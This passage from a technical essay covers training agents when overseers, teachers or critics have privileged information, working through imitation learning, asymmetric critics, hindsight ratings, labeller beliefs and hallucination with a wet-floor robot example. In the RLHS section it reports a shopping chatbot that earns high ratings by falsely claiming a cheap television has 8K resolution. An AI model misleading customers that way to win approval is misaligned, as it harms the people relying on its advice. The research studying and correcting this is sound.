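where A is the estimated value of the planner's action minus the value of the robot's own behaviour, and τ is a setting. The robot estimates both values from its own observations. This would work well on the wet floor. Once the robot has learned to go slowly, a "fast" label has A = 2 − 6 = −4 and, with τ = 1, a weight of 0.018. A "slow" label has A = 0 and a weight of 0.5. The robot would almost ignore the advice that is bad for it on average.

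Their robot reached the goal in every test. An earlier method that phases out its guidance succeeded 35 percent of the time on average, with very large differences between runs, and two standard reinforcement learning methods without a planner failed. But the obstacles were in the same places in every episode, so the robot could learn where they were from its own position. Its early failures were therefore mostly decision errors, and the experiment is better evidence that a planner can speed up learning than that a robot can cope with obstacles it cannot locate.

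### Adapting the teacher to the learner

Another approach is to change what the teacher does. *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* (Warrington, Lavington and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a frozen lake with a patch of weak ice that only the teacher can locate. The teacher can safely walk close to the patch, but a learner that copies this route may fall through. The paper's method, A2D, trains the two together. The learner imitates the teacher, and A2D then adjusts the teacher's policy to increase the reward the learner gets by imitating it.

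Suppose the teacher goes fast with probability a on dry floors and b on wet ones. Its average reward is 6 + 3.2a − 7.2b, which is highest at a = 1 and b = 0. A learner that copies it goes fast with probability 0.8a + 0.2b and averages 6 − 3.2a − 0.8b, which is highest when a and b are both zero. A teacher trained to maximize the learner's reward would therefore go slowly on every floor. Its own reward would fall from 9.2 to 6, while the learner's would rise from 2.8 to 6.

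In Warrington and colleagues' experiments, learners trained this way outperformed both learners that imitated a fixed teacher and learners trained directly by reinforcement learning. But the method requires a teacher that training can change. Weihs and colleagues couldn't use it because their teachers were fixed programs that computed shortest paths. A human demonstrator may also find it hard to act as if the floor were invisible.

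Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, restrict the teacher's information from the start. They train two networks to convert the teacher's and the learner's observations of the same situation into nearly identical lists of numbers, so the lists can retain only information available to both. The teacher then learns a policy from reward using only its list, and the learner runs the same policy on its own list.

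RAIL was tested on four simulated tasks. In Corners, the agent starts at the centre of a 9 × 9 grid and has 60 steps to reach a target corner that only the teacher's observations reveal. In TunnelVision, the teacher sees all the neighbouring cells, while the learner sees only the three in front of it and has to turn to look for obstacles. In CollectHealth, the agent has to navigate a simulated room. The table shows the share of episodes in which the learner succeeded.

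| Training method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recorded demonstrations | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| DAgger | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| RAIL | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

When Mammadov and colleagues gave the learner the same information as the teacher, all the imitation methods matched or nearly matched the teacher's performance. This is good evidence that the difference in information caused the failures. They also tried to predict the target corner from RAIL's shared numbers and were right 25.4 percent of the time, which is about chance. When they let the reward signal alter the networks that produce these numbers, the teacher still always succeeded in Corners, but the learner's success rate fell to 0.28, evidently because the networks had started to pass on information that only the teacher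 had.

RAIL can score perfectly even when the hidden feature slows the learner down. A teacher who knows the target corner can reach it in four moves, while an agent that doesn't know may need 28 moves to visit all four. Both count as successes because the limit is 60 steps. Mammadov and colleagues also measure the imitation gap against RAIL's own restricted teacher, so a robot and teacher that both went slowly on every floor would have no gap, although the robot would still earn 3.2 less than one that could see the water. In Corners and TunnelVision, reinforcement learning did just as well without a teacher, so the clearer benefits of RAIL are in tasks with more complex observations, such as CollectHealth.

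### When the history reveals the hidden feature

Copying is more promising when the learner can work out the hidden feature as it goes. Suppose again that the floor stays wet or dry for ten crossings and that the robot sees its scores. In each of the overseer's demonstrations, the speed stays the same for all ten crossings. But a robot that learns only this pattern picks its first speed at random, choosing fast or slow as often as the overseer does, and then repeats it. On a wet floor it may score −30 ten times in a row. Across wet and dry floors, its total averages 28, compared with 60 for always going slowly.

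Now suppose the overseer labels crossings that the robot itself makes. After a fast crossing that scored −30, the label is always "slow", and after one that scored 10, it is always "fast". The robot can learn to respond to the score instead of repeating its last speed. Even if it keeps matching the teacher's frequencies until its first fast crossing, its total averages 84, close to the 84.8 it would earn by deliberately going fast on the first crossing and then adapting.

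In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) describe the first robot's mistake as a delusion, in which an agent treats its own actions as evidence about the task. When the teacher goes fast, that is evidence that the floor is dry, because the teacher can see it, but the robot's own speed isn't evidence of anything. The problem can arise in any model, including a language model, that learns to predict a teacher's next action and then acts on its own predictions. It arises only if a hidden factor influences the recorded actions.

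The remedy is to treat the agent's own actions as interventions, so that the agent learns about the task only from the effects of those actions. Ortega and colleagues train a model to do this. At each point in the model's own history, the teacher labels the action it would have taken, and the model learns to predict observations from what actually happened.

In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) worked out when labels on the learner's own behaviour are enough. They used a test problem from Ortega and colleagues in which the agent repeatedly chooses among five levers, one of which is correct throughout the episode. After each pull, the agent gets a signal, sometimes wrong, of whether that lever was correct. The teacher knows the correct lever and usually pulls it.

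Suppose the teacher is right 95 percent of the time and the signal 80 percent of the time. The learner pulls a lever at random and gets a signal that it was incorrect. If the learner counts only the signal, the probability that this lever is correct falls from 20 percent to about 6 percent. But if it treats its own pull as the teacher's choice, the lever seems 76 times as likely to be correct as each other lever before the signal, and 19 times as likely after it. The probability rises to 83 percent, so the learner will probably pull the same lever again and become more confident even if the signal is negative again.

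In the simulations by Swamy and colleagues, learners trained on recordings often got stuck in this way, and after 2,000 pulls still chose the correct lever only a fifth of the time. Small changes in the reliability of the teacher or the signal could determine whether a learner recovered. Less reliable teachers often made recovery easier, because a pull was weaker evidence about the correct lever. Learners that treated their own actions as interventions matched the teacher whenever the signal carried any information.

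Their theorem guarantees that on-policy imitation, which trains on the learner's own behaviour, eventually matches the teacher's average reward per step under three conditions. The history must eventually reveal the hidden feature, the learner must be able to recover from early mistakes with a limited loss of reward, and the learner's network must be able to represent a policy that matches the teacher in the long run. Learners trained only on recordings have no such guarantee, and in some tasks their early mistakes hold down their average reward indefinitely. The guarantee wouldn't help a robot that crosses each floor only once, or one that breaks when it slips.

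Swamy and colleagues also trained a simulated animal to run at a speed that only the teacher knew. The learner could tell only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Giving it the last five time steps made imitation from recordings worse, because the learner tended to repeat its previous action. DAgger's performance didn't drop sharply, and it eventually predicted the teacher's actions better with this history than without it.

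If the history never reveals the hidden feature, imitation may still work when the feature affects the teacher's actions in ways that don't matter, or when other observations can stand in for it. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) presents an algorithm that uses a diagram of which variables influence which to determine whether a learner can match the teacher over a series of actions. One of its examples is a car that learns from video of human drivers, who could hear other cars' horns that the video doesn't capture.

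### Distilling a teacher or learning from reward

The case for imitation is strongest when the learner can almost infer what the teacher sees. Suppose the robot has a moisture sensor that is right 99 percent of the time on both wet and dry floors. If the robot chose each action as often as the teacher does after the same reading, it would earn 8.81 on average, compared with 9.10 for the best policy that uses the sensor. The loss from copying shrinks from 3.2 to about 0.28. Copying the teacher's most common choice after each reading would eliminate the remaining loss.

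Imitation also gives the learner guidance at every step, while a reward may arrive only at the end or not at all. In one task that Weihs and colleagues tested, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping in lava. The teacher knew the whole map, while the learner saw only part of it. After about a million steps of training, imitation still scored 0.88 out of 1, while reinforcement learning, which relied on crossing by chance to get a reward, scored 0.

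In *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, Pinto and colleagues (2017) trained robots that saw only images. Robots that imitated a teacher with access to the full state learned much faster at first, but levelled off below robots trained by reinforcement learning with a critic that saw the state.

Song and colleagues studied what determines which method works best. Their teachers were policies trained on the full state of a simulated body, and the students learned to imitate them using only recent images. When the body moved exactly as commanded, DAgger did best on all three walking and running tasks and took less time than reinforcement learning, even counting the time to train the teacher. Imitation from recordings did about as well only on the easiest task.

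They then added random noise to the motor commands, and reinforcement learning overtook DAgger as the noise increased. Giving the learner more recent images didn't help distillation but sometimes improved reinforcement learning.

Their theory suggests why. Suppose each observation identifies the state, except that with a small probability δ it may be misleading. If the body moves predictably, a learner can combine successive observations to correct the occasional misleading one. The loss from ideal distillation is then at most proportional to δ, however long the episode lasts. If the state changes randomly at every step, earlier observations don't help identify the present state. The learner's behaviour can then drift further from the teacher's with every step, however much it remembers. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it doesn't have to reproduce actions that depend on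 the exact state.

The best teacher may also be one trained under harsher conditions than the learner will face. Song and colleagues trained several teachers with different amounts of motor noise, then distilled each into a learner that would face the same moderate level. Some teachers trained with more noise than that produced better learners than the teacher trained at that level. The improvement was substantial for a simulated humanoid and modest for a simulated dog, and it disappeared when the target task had no noise. Song and colleagues suggest that noise makes a teacher act more consistently across similar states, so its choices are easier to predict when the learner isn't sure which state it is in.

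### Advice while the agent acts

An overseer can also suggest an action just before the robot chooses. This gives the robot information about the floor it is on, as braking it halfway across does. If the overseer advised the robot before every crossing, the robot could follow the advice and earn 9.2 on average. If the overseer advised it on only 5 percent of crossings and it went slowly on the rest, it would average 6.16.

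Frazier and Riedl (2019), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning in Minecraft with Action Advice*, ran an early test in a game world full of similar-looking places. The agent had to walk through a corridor of hedges to reach a character on the far side of the map. In place of a human adviser, the researchers used a program with perfect knowledge of the map so that they could control how often it gave advice and how accurate the advice was. The program advised the agent 1 or 5 percent of the time, and was right either always or half the time.

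Agents that received advice learned much faster than an agent without it, even though they could take only 1,000 actions per episode and the agent without advice could take 1,500. Inaccurate advice was also better than none. With four directions to choose from, a suggestion that is right half the time still narrows the choice, though on the wet floor it would be no better than a coin flip.

The most successful agent kept following each piece of advice for two more steps. Frazier and Riedl describe the adviser as a memory aid, because an agent between two identical hedges often needs to keep going despite seeing nothing new. Continuing to follow old advice works when the right direction stays the same for a while. If each crossing has a new floor, a robot that kept following an old call of "fast" would average only 2 on later crossings.

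Both kinds of agent considered advice only when they had low confidence in their own choice. The agent that followed each suggestion only once used less advice, perhaps because it became confident while walking along the walls of the maze. Considering advice only when confidence is low makes sense if the adviser is a more experienced player, but it makes less sense if the adviser sees more. A robot can be certain that going slowly is best on average and still gain 4 points by following a call of "fast" on a dry floor.

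## How an overseer's extra information can help the agent learn

Advice before each crossing can raise the robot's average to 9.2, but only while the overseer is there to give it. After the overseer leaves, the robot can again average at most 6. The overseer's better view can still help during training. It may change which policy the robot learns, or let the robot learn the same policy from fewer crossings.

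### When better information changes the policy

Training on scores pushes the agent, at each history, toward the action with the highest average score across all situations consistent with that history. Giving the overseer extra information therefore improves the best outcome training can reach only if it changes which action has the highest average score.

Suppose an overseer watches through a camera that shows the robot's speed but not the water or the skids. The overseer rates every fast crossing 10 and every slow one 6, so the robot learns to go fast and actually earns 2 on average. An overseer who sees the water rates fast crossings of wet floors −30, so the robot learns to go slowly and earns 6, which is 4 points more per crossing.

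No further information would help this robot earn more. An overseer who also measured the water's depth could explain each skid better, but going slowly would still be the best policy.

The overseer doesn't need to notice all of the water. If it notices a share c of the wet floors and rates the other fast crossings 10, fast crossings average 10 − 8c, so going slowly gets the higher average rating once c is above one half. Raising c from 0 to 40 percent therefore gains nothing, raising it from 40 to 60 percent gains all 4 points, and raising it from 60 to 100 percent gains nothing more. An overseer who never sees water could also teach the right policy by rating every fast crossing 2, provided it knows how often floors are wet and how bad a skid is.

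The same information can help more if the agent observes more. Suppose the robot has a warning light that comes on whenever the floor is wet. An overseer who can't see water rates fast crossings 10 whether the light is on or off, so the robot learns to ignore the light and earns 2. An overseer who sees the water teaches it to slow down when the light is on, and it earns 9.2, so seeing the water now adds 7.2 points.

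### Ratings given in hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), tested better-informed ratings on chatbots that advise shoppers. In their main task, a customer needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and chooses among three products. The chatbot can see a table of the products' features, but the customer can't. If the customer rates the conversation as soon as it ends, the chatbot can get a high rating by falsely claiming that a cheap television has 8K resolution. In RLHS, the customer rates the conversation after learning whether the purchase met the requirement.

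A larger language model played the customer and simulated the outcomes. Liang and colleagues measured each chatbot's true utility to the customer. Buying nothing counted as 0, and buying a product without the required feature counted as −1. Otherwise, utility was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. On a satisfaction scale from −1 to 1, a small model trained on immediate ratings scored 0.97, but its true utility was −0.71. Training on hindsight ratings instead lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised true utility to 0.18.

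They also ran a study with 200 people, who talked to one of two versions of another small model.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating just after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought. Hindsight could make such a difference because the chatbot already had the product table in its history. It could tell true claims from false ones, so better ratings could teach it to act differently in each case. The experiment is good evidence that correcting misleading ratings helps, but it doesn't test whether hindsight helps a chatbot that lacks the facts.

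The customer's hindsight was also incomplete, because it covered only the product bought. In one example, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings recommended a $950 model as the only suitable one, although a $770 model also had adjustable racks. The purchase met the requirement, so its outcome gave the customer no reason to lower the rating. A rater who could see all three products would have known the advice was wrong.

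Simulated outcomes can be inaccurate, but the chatbot can't improve its rating by misleading the simulator if the simulator never reads the conversation. When the chatbot's own small model simulated the outcomes, true utility was 0.12, not much below the 0.18 with the larger model.

Liang and colleagues also derive how far ahead a rater needs to see. If the rater sees N steps of consequences, the estimated difference in value between two policies is wrong by at most

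γ^(N+1) (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 for a rater who sees no further steps and about 1.1 for one who sees 20.

### Information that only speeds up learning

Once the average scores favour the right action, extra information can't improve the best policy, but it can reduce the noise in training. The effect is easy to calculate for a policy gradient method, which adjusts the policy a little after each crossing. Suppose the robot goes fast with probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is a number called the logit. After each crossing, the method changes θ in proportion to

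g = (R − b) × d log π(a)/dθ

Here R is the score, π(a) is the probability of the chosen action, and b is a baseline, a number subtracted to reduce noise. The derivative is 1 − q after a fast crossing and −q after a slow one. The robot's average reward is 6 − 4q, so its slope with respect to θ is −4q(1 − q). For a robot that goes fast half the time, the slope is −1, and g should average −1 too.

The table compares three ways to calculate g for this robot. The usual baseline is the policy's average reward, which is 4. An overseer who sees the floor can instead use the average for that floor, which is 8 if dry and −12 if wet. Or the overseer can replace the score with an expected-value grade, which is the action's average value over all the situations consistent with what the agent observed. That grade is 2 for going fast and 6 for going slowly, with a baseline of 4.

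| Crossing | Probability | g with average baseline | g with floor-specific baseline | g with expected-value grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, dry | 0.4 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Slow, dry | 0.4 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Fast, wet | 0.1 | −17 | −9 | −1 |
| Slow, wet | 0.1 | −1 | −9 | −1 |
| Mean | | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Variance | | 32 | 16 | 0 |

With the average baseline, the mean of g² is 0.4 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 289 = 33, and subtracting the squared mean of 1 gives a variance of 32. With the floor-specific baseline, the mean of g² is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 81 = 17, so the variance is 16. With an expected-value grade, g is always −1, so the variance is 0.

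The baseline can depend on the floor without changing the mean because the robot chooses its speed without seeing the floor. On any given floor, the derivatives +½ and −½ are equally likely, so whatever number the overseer subtracts cancels out on average.

Averaging over n crossings divides the variance by n. The estimated slope is therefore two standard errors from zero after 128 crossings with the average baseline and after 64 with the floor-specific baseline. With expected-value grades, a single crossing gives the exact slope. All three methods lead to the same policy if training continues long enough, but if crossings are limited, the robot may do better with a less noisy method.

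Seeing the floor removes only half the variance because the better speed still differs between floors. If the floor were always dry and the only hidden feature were the parcel's value (0 or 40), a baseline that depended on that value would reduce the variance from 100 to 0.

Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) examines a similar question about pay, in which an employer can see a worker's output but not the worker's effort. Under his informativeness principle, an extra signal lets the employer write a better contract if the signal and output together provide information about effort that output alone does not. Rainfall by itself reveals nothing about a farmer's effort, but a good harvest is more impressive in a drought. The floor-specific baseline also allows for luck by comparing each score with what was possible on that floor. However, Holmström's employer uses the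 signal to infer a hidden action, while the overseer already sees the robot's speed and uses the floor to judge what that speed was worth. Noisy pay is also costly because the worker dislikes risk, whereas noise in the robot's feedback only makes training take longer.

### Critics that see more than the agent

In practice, a learned network often estimates the values that the overseer calculated above. An actor-critic method trains an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The finished agent doesn't need the critic, so the critic can use privileged information, meaning information that is available during training but withheld from the agent once it is in use. An actor-critic method whose critic uses such information is called asymmetric.

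In *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, the actor received camera images while the critic received exact positions and velocities from a simulator. Pinto and colleagues ran the trained policies on a real robot arm without real-world training. The arm succeeded in all five attempts at each of three tasks: picking up a block, pushing it forward and moving it to a target. When the critic had received only images, the arm failed every attempt. A policy trained with DAgger to imitate a full-state expert picked up the block in three of five attempts but always failed at the other two tasks. Transfer to the real arm also depended on varying the simulator's textures, lighting and camera position during training.

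Baisero and Amato (2021) point out in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* that these tasks hid very little from the actor. The images showed practically the whole workspace, so the critic's main advantage was that it didn't have to learn to interpret them. They also show that a critic seeing only the state can mislead an agent when important information is hidden, because the state doesn't reveal what the agent already knows.

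Take the robot that can test the floor before crossing, at a cost of 1. A common method credits each action with

r + V(next) − V(now)

where r is the immediate reward, V is the critic's estimate, and there is no discounting. If the critic sees only the floor and the robot's position, its estimate is the same before and after the test, since the test changes neither. The test therefore gets a credit of −1 on every floor. All the credit for the better crossing that follows goes to the choice of speed, so the robot would learn never to test.

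Giving the critic the agent's history as well as the state solves this. Suppose the robot tests the floor half the time and then picks the right speed, and goes slowly whenever it skips the test. Before the test, the crossing is worth 7.5 on a dry floor and 5.5 on a wet one. After the test, it is worth 10 on a dry floor and 6 on a wet one. The test's credit is 1.5 on dry floors and −0.5 on wet ones, for an average of 1.1, so the robot learns to test more often.

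Baisero and Amato prove that this works in general. The value of a history and state together, averaged over the states consistent with that history, equals the value of the history, so the policy gradient is unbiased. They also prove that the value of a state alone is generally not well defined. Calculating it would require averaging over all the histories that could have led to the state, including histories of different lengths.

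They tested the critics on eight navigation tasks, with 20 runs for each method. In two of the tasks, the agent had to choose between heaven and hell at a fork, and could first visit a priest to find out which way heaven was. Only agents whose critic saw both history and state learned to solve these tasks. This critic also outperformed the other two on both shopping tasks, and matched an ordinary history critic on three other tasks. The state-only critic was competitive on only one of the eight tasks.

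It is less clear why seeing the state helps at all. The policy gradient requires the value of the history, which corresponds to an expected-value grade, and a perfect critic could calculate it from the history alone. Including the true state can even add noise, as the floor does in the table above. Baisero and Amato conjecture that the state makes values easier to learn because it roughly summarizes the history, and that any other state drawn at random from the agent's belief could work equally well.

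Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025) offer a more specific explanation in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*. They derive limits on how far two actor-critic methods can be from the best policy after a given amount of training. The critic in each method receives the agent's summary of its history, and one critic also receives the state. The limit for the method without the state includes terms for the difference between the belief about the state based on the full history and the belief based on the summary. These terms disappear when the critic sees the state.

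The corridor with two identical-looking states shows what these terms measure. One-step learning overvalued one of the states and sent the agent away from the goal. A critic that could tell the states apart would value both correctly, so the agent could learn to keep stepping right without being able to distinguish them itself.

This advantage comes from correcting for an imperfect summary. The robot on the wet floor has only one observation to summarise, so its summary is perfect and the terms are zero. The information gap does not change, because the best policy is the same with either critic.

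The method of Lambrechts and colleagues updates the policy by fitting the critic's estimates with features that the policy can observe, and the error in this fit can be larger when the critic is given the state. For the robot that goes fast half the time, an ordinary critic estimates that a fast crossing is 2 points worse than average, which the policy's features can fit exactly. A critic that is given the floor's condition estimates that a fast crossing is 2 points better than average on dry floors and 18 points worse on wet ones. The policy's features can't fit both estimates, and the best fit has a typical error of 8 points.

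These results apply to linear critics and fixed summaries, but most practical systems use neural networks that learn their own summaries. Later in 2025, Song and colleagues wrote that the theory of these methods was still largely unexplored, apart from some evidence that privileged information can reduce the data or computation needed.

### Choosing what to show the critic

A designer may not have the full state, or the state may contain a lot that doesn't matter. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2026) prove in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* that the critic can use any signal that depends on the state without biasing the policy gradient, as long as it also sees the history. The signal could even be the action that a better-informed teacher would take. The overseer's labels of "fast" and "slow" mislead a robot that copies them, but its critic could safely use them to infer whether the floor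 is wet.

Two tests have been proposed for choosing which of the overseer's signals to use in training. The first, which can be run before training, predicts both the return and the signal from the agent's history and action, then checks whether the prediction errors are related. If they are, the signal contains information about the return that the history lacks. The second trains one critic with the signal and one without it, then compares how well they predict returns.

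Ebi and colleagues tried the tests on an artificial task with five features. The agent saw the first two, but the reward depended almost entirely on the last two. They measured learning by adding up the average returns during training. An ordinary critic scored 106,000, a critic with every feature except the irrelevant third one scored 123,000, and a critic with all five scored 119,000. The scores varied by about 18,000 between runs, so the results are only weak evidence that removing the third feature helped. Both tests correctly favoured signals that included the last two features.

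They also compared the method with others on twelve benchmark tasks. Critics with selected signals often matched or outperformed critics with the full state, for example in a memory game where many details in the full state were probably irrelevant. But the full state worked slightly better in the heaven-and-hell task, and an ordinary critic did best in a task that required remembering the first observation.

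The tests identify signals that help predict returns, but these signals may not affect the best action. For example, the value of the robot's parcel would pass both tests, although it never affects the best speed.

Privileged information can also help an agent learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. In *Reinformed Dreamer*, Lambrechts, Bolland and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in an earlier method that trained such a model to predict privileged information. During training, the network that encoded each new situation received only the agent's observation, so it couldn't make good use of information the observation lacked. Their method adds a second encoder that receives the privileged information during training and guides the first. Across several sets of benchmarks, their method matched or outperformed earlier ones in learning speed and final performance.

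### Judging an action by its outcome or its expected value

An overseer who sees the floor can grade the robot's choice by its outcome, by a hindsight label, or by its expected value. The table shows the grades under each method. The hindsight label is 1 if the robot chose the best speed for that floor and 0 otherwise.

| Judged by | Fast, dry | Fast, wet | Slow, dry | Slow, wet | Average for fast | Average for slow |
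|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 10 | −30 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Hindsight label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Expected value | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 |

The robot learns to go slowly from either outcomes or expected values, though learning from outcomes takes longer. Hindsight labels again leave out the size of a mistake, so the robot learns to go fast. An overseer could fix this by grading each choice on how many points it lost compared with the best speed for that floor. Fast crossings lose 7.2 points on average and slow ones 3.2, so the robot would learn to go slowly.

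People find it hard to ignore outcomes when they judge decisions. Baron and Hershey showed this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), five studies in which students judged other people's medical decisions and gambles. In one case, a surgeon performed a heart operation that carried an 8 percent risk of death. The students knew everything relevant that the surgeon had known, but they rated the decision more highly when the patient survived. In the gambles, they also rated a choice more highly when the rejected option turned out badly. Students who were asked said that outcomes should not affect their ratings.

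Outcome bias is a mistake when judging a single decision, but in training it may only add noise. Suppose the overseer's grade is always halfway between the outcome and the expected value. Fast crossings still average 2, and the variance of their grades is 64, compared with 256 for outcomes alone. The robot would still learn to go slowly. But if the overseer marks good outcomes as passes and bad ones as failures, the grades again don't show how large the mistakes were.

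### Misjudging what the agent saw

To give expected-value grades, the overseer has to know what the agent observed and ignore everything else it knows. If it wrongly believes the robot can see water, it will grade fast crossings 10 on dry floors and −30 on wet ones. These grades equal the outcomes, so they are noisy but correct on average.

Underestimating what the robot sees does more harm. Suppose the robot has a warning light that the overseer doesn't know about. The overseer grades every fast crossing 2 and every slow one 6, so the robot learns to go slowly even when the light is off. It earns 6 on average, although it could have learned to earn 9.2.

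The overseer may also have hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after it has happened. Suppose only 8 percent of floors are wet, so going fast is worth 6.8 and is the better choice. The overseer correctly grades fast crossings of dry floors 6.8. But whenever it sees water, it decides that the robot should have thought there was a 50 percent chance of water, and grades the crossing −10. The grades for fast crossings then average about 5.5, so the robot learns to go slowly. More grades would only make this error more certain, because the overseer counts the water twice, once when it occurs and again by exaggerating how likely it was.

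### Beliefs about what the agent will do next

An overseer who grades one step of a longer task also has to judge how well the agent will handle the rest. Suppose the robot must choose between the main floor and a carpeted detour worth 7. An overseer who mistakenly believes the robot will be able to see water values the main floor at 9.2 and prefers it. But the robot can earn at most 6 there, because it can't make the later choice the overseer predicts. In this case, overestimating what the robot sees leads to the wrong policy and loses the robot a point.

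In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) study this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Their theory covers limits on an agent's capability in general, such as poor control or too little training, and doesn't specifically address what the agent has observed. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A labeller who expects perfect driving will prefer the cliff road, but training the car on that preference could be disastrous if it drives imperfectly.

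They model a labeller who compares actions by how well things would go if the agent followed an imagined policy afterwards. The ideal belief is whichever one leads to the best policy that training can produce from the available comparisons. If the labeller's estimate of an action's value differs from the ideal by δ in one situation, the trained policy loses at most

δ / (1 − γ)

compared with the policy the ideal belief would produce. With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 point could cost up to 10. The proof assumes that the labeller compares single steps without random errors, and that training produces a policy that respects every comparison.

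Dandekar and colleagues then simulated an agent crossing a grid with a goal worth 200 and two cliff squares worth −200. The agent sometimes moved at random, and the labeller had a belief about how often this happened. The table gives the average return after training, with the result for the correct belief in bold.

| Labeller's belief about random moves | Actual rate 0 | Actual rate 0.1 | Actual rate 0.3 | Actual rate 0.5 |
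|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **7.92** | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | **1.47** | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | **−3.70** | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | **−7.36** |

At three of the four rates of random moves, the agent did best when the labeller expected the correct rate. The exception was 0.1, where the agent did better when the labeller expected no random moves. At 0.3 and 0.5, labellers who expected no random moves taught the agent to walk too close to the cliff, though at 0.3 the correct belief had only a small advantage.

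They also tested whether people's beliefs affect their preferences. Some participants watched a simulated car drive well, some watched it crash, and others saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos, each pair showing a faster drive and a more cautious one. Participants who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the car drive well. The effect was small but statistically significant. The group that saw neither video did not differ significantly from the other two. Each group had 46 people after the researchers removed those who failed attention checks, and the analysis used only answers given with very high confidence.

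Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling labellers about an agent's known limits, or showing them its latest behaviour between rounds of labelling. An overseer who knew that the robot's camera can't detect water would choose the detour. But they caution that labellers may need technical expertise to use this information.

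## Language models trained on information they do not have

An overseer can check whether a robot's camera detects water, but finding out what a language model knows is much harder. The people who write example answers for a chatbot can look things up or read a worked solution first, while the chatbot has to answer without this help. When it gets an answer wrong, it may lack a fact, or it may have everything it needs but not have worked out the answer. A labeller sees a wrong answer either way, but feedback can do much more about unfinished reasoning than about missing facts.

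### Missing facts and missing computation

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give an example of each problem. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They also asked it how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts, but the correct answer is 1.

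Reasoning for longer cannot give a model a birthday it never learned, but it can help the model count the letters in DEEPSEEK, because the word is in the question. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons at length before answering, counts letters reliably by spelling the word out. Spelling it out helps because language models read text in chunks called tokens, which may split the word into D, EEP, SEE and K.

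A language model gets most of its facts from its training text, so its history has to include that text as well as the question. If the labeller knows a birthday that appears in neither, that birthday is a hidden feature, and the loss from the model not knowing it is an information gap. A wrong letter count is a decision error, because the model could get the right answer by using the same history better.

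Unlike the state of the floor, which changes between crossings, a person's birthday is always the same. A labeller can therefore teach the model one person's birthday by adding the date to the training data, but this doesn't help with anyone else's, because no pattern connects them.

It is sometimes unclear whether a model has the information it needs to answer a question. A coded message may fully determine its meaning, but decoding it may take more computation than any computer can perform. For practical purposes the model lacks the fact, and Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as a valid answer.

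### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples, often answers written by people. Suppose a labeller knows someone's birthday and gives it in an answer, but the pretraining text never mentioned that person. The model can fit this example by memorising the date, or by becoming more likely to give dates even when it has to guess.

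Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, trace this conjecture to several people, including the AI researcher John Schulman (2023). They tested it on PaLM 2-S, a Google model. To find out what the model knew, they asked it each question 170 times, varying the example questions in the prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. Then they fine-tuned copies of the model on equal-sized sets of questions with different shares of unknown facts.

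The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, the unknown facts had done little harm. After 50 passes, the model had learned them all, and its accuracy had dropped. The table shows the results for a copy trained only on unknown facts.

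| Test questions | Accuracy at its peak | Accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| All | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| Facts the original model always got right | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Facts the original model never got right | 0.6% | 3.2% |

None of the test questions had appeared in training. Memorising one set of unknown facts taught the model almost nothing about other unknown facts, and the model could no longer answer many questions it had always answered correctly before. The damage also affected other kinds of question. For example, learning where places are could cause mistakes about who founded an organisation.

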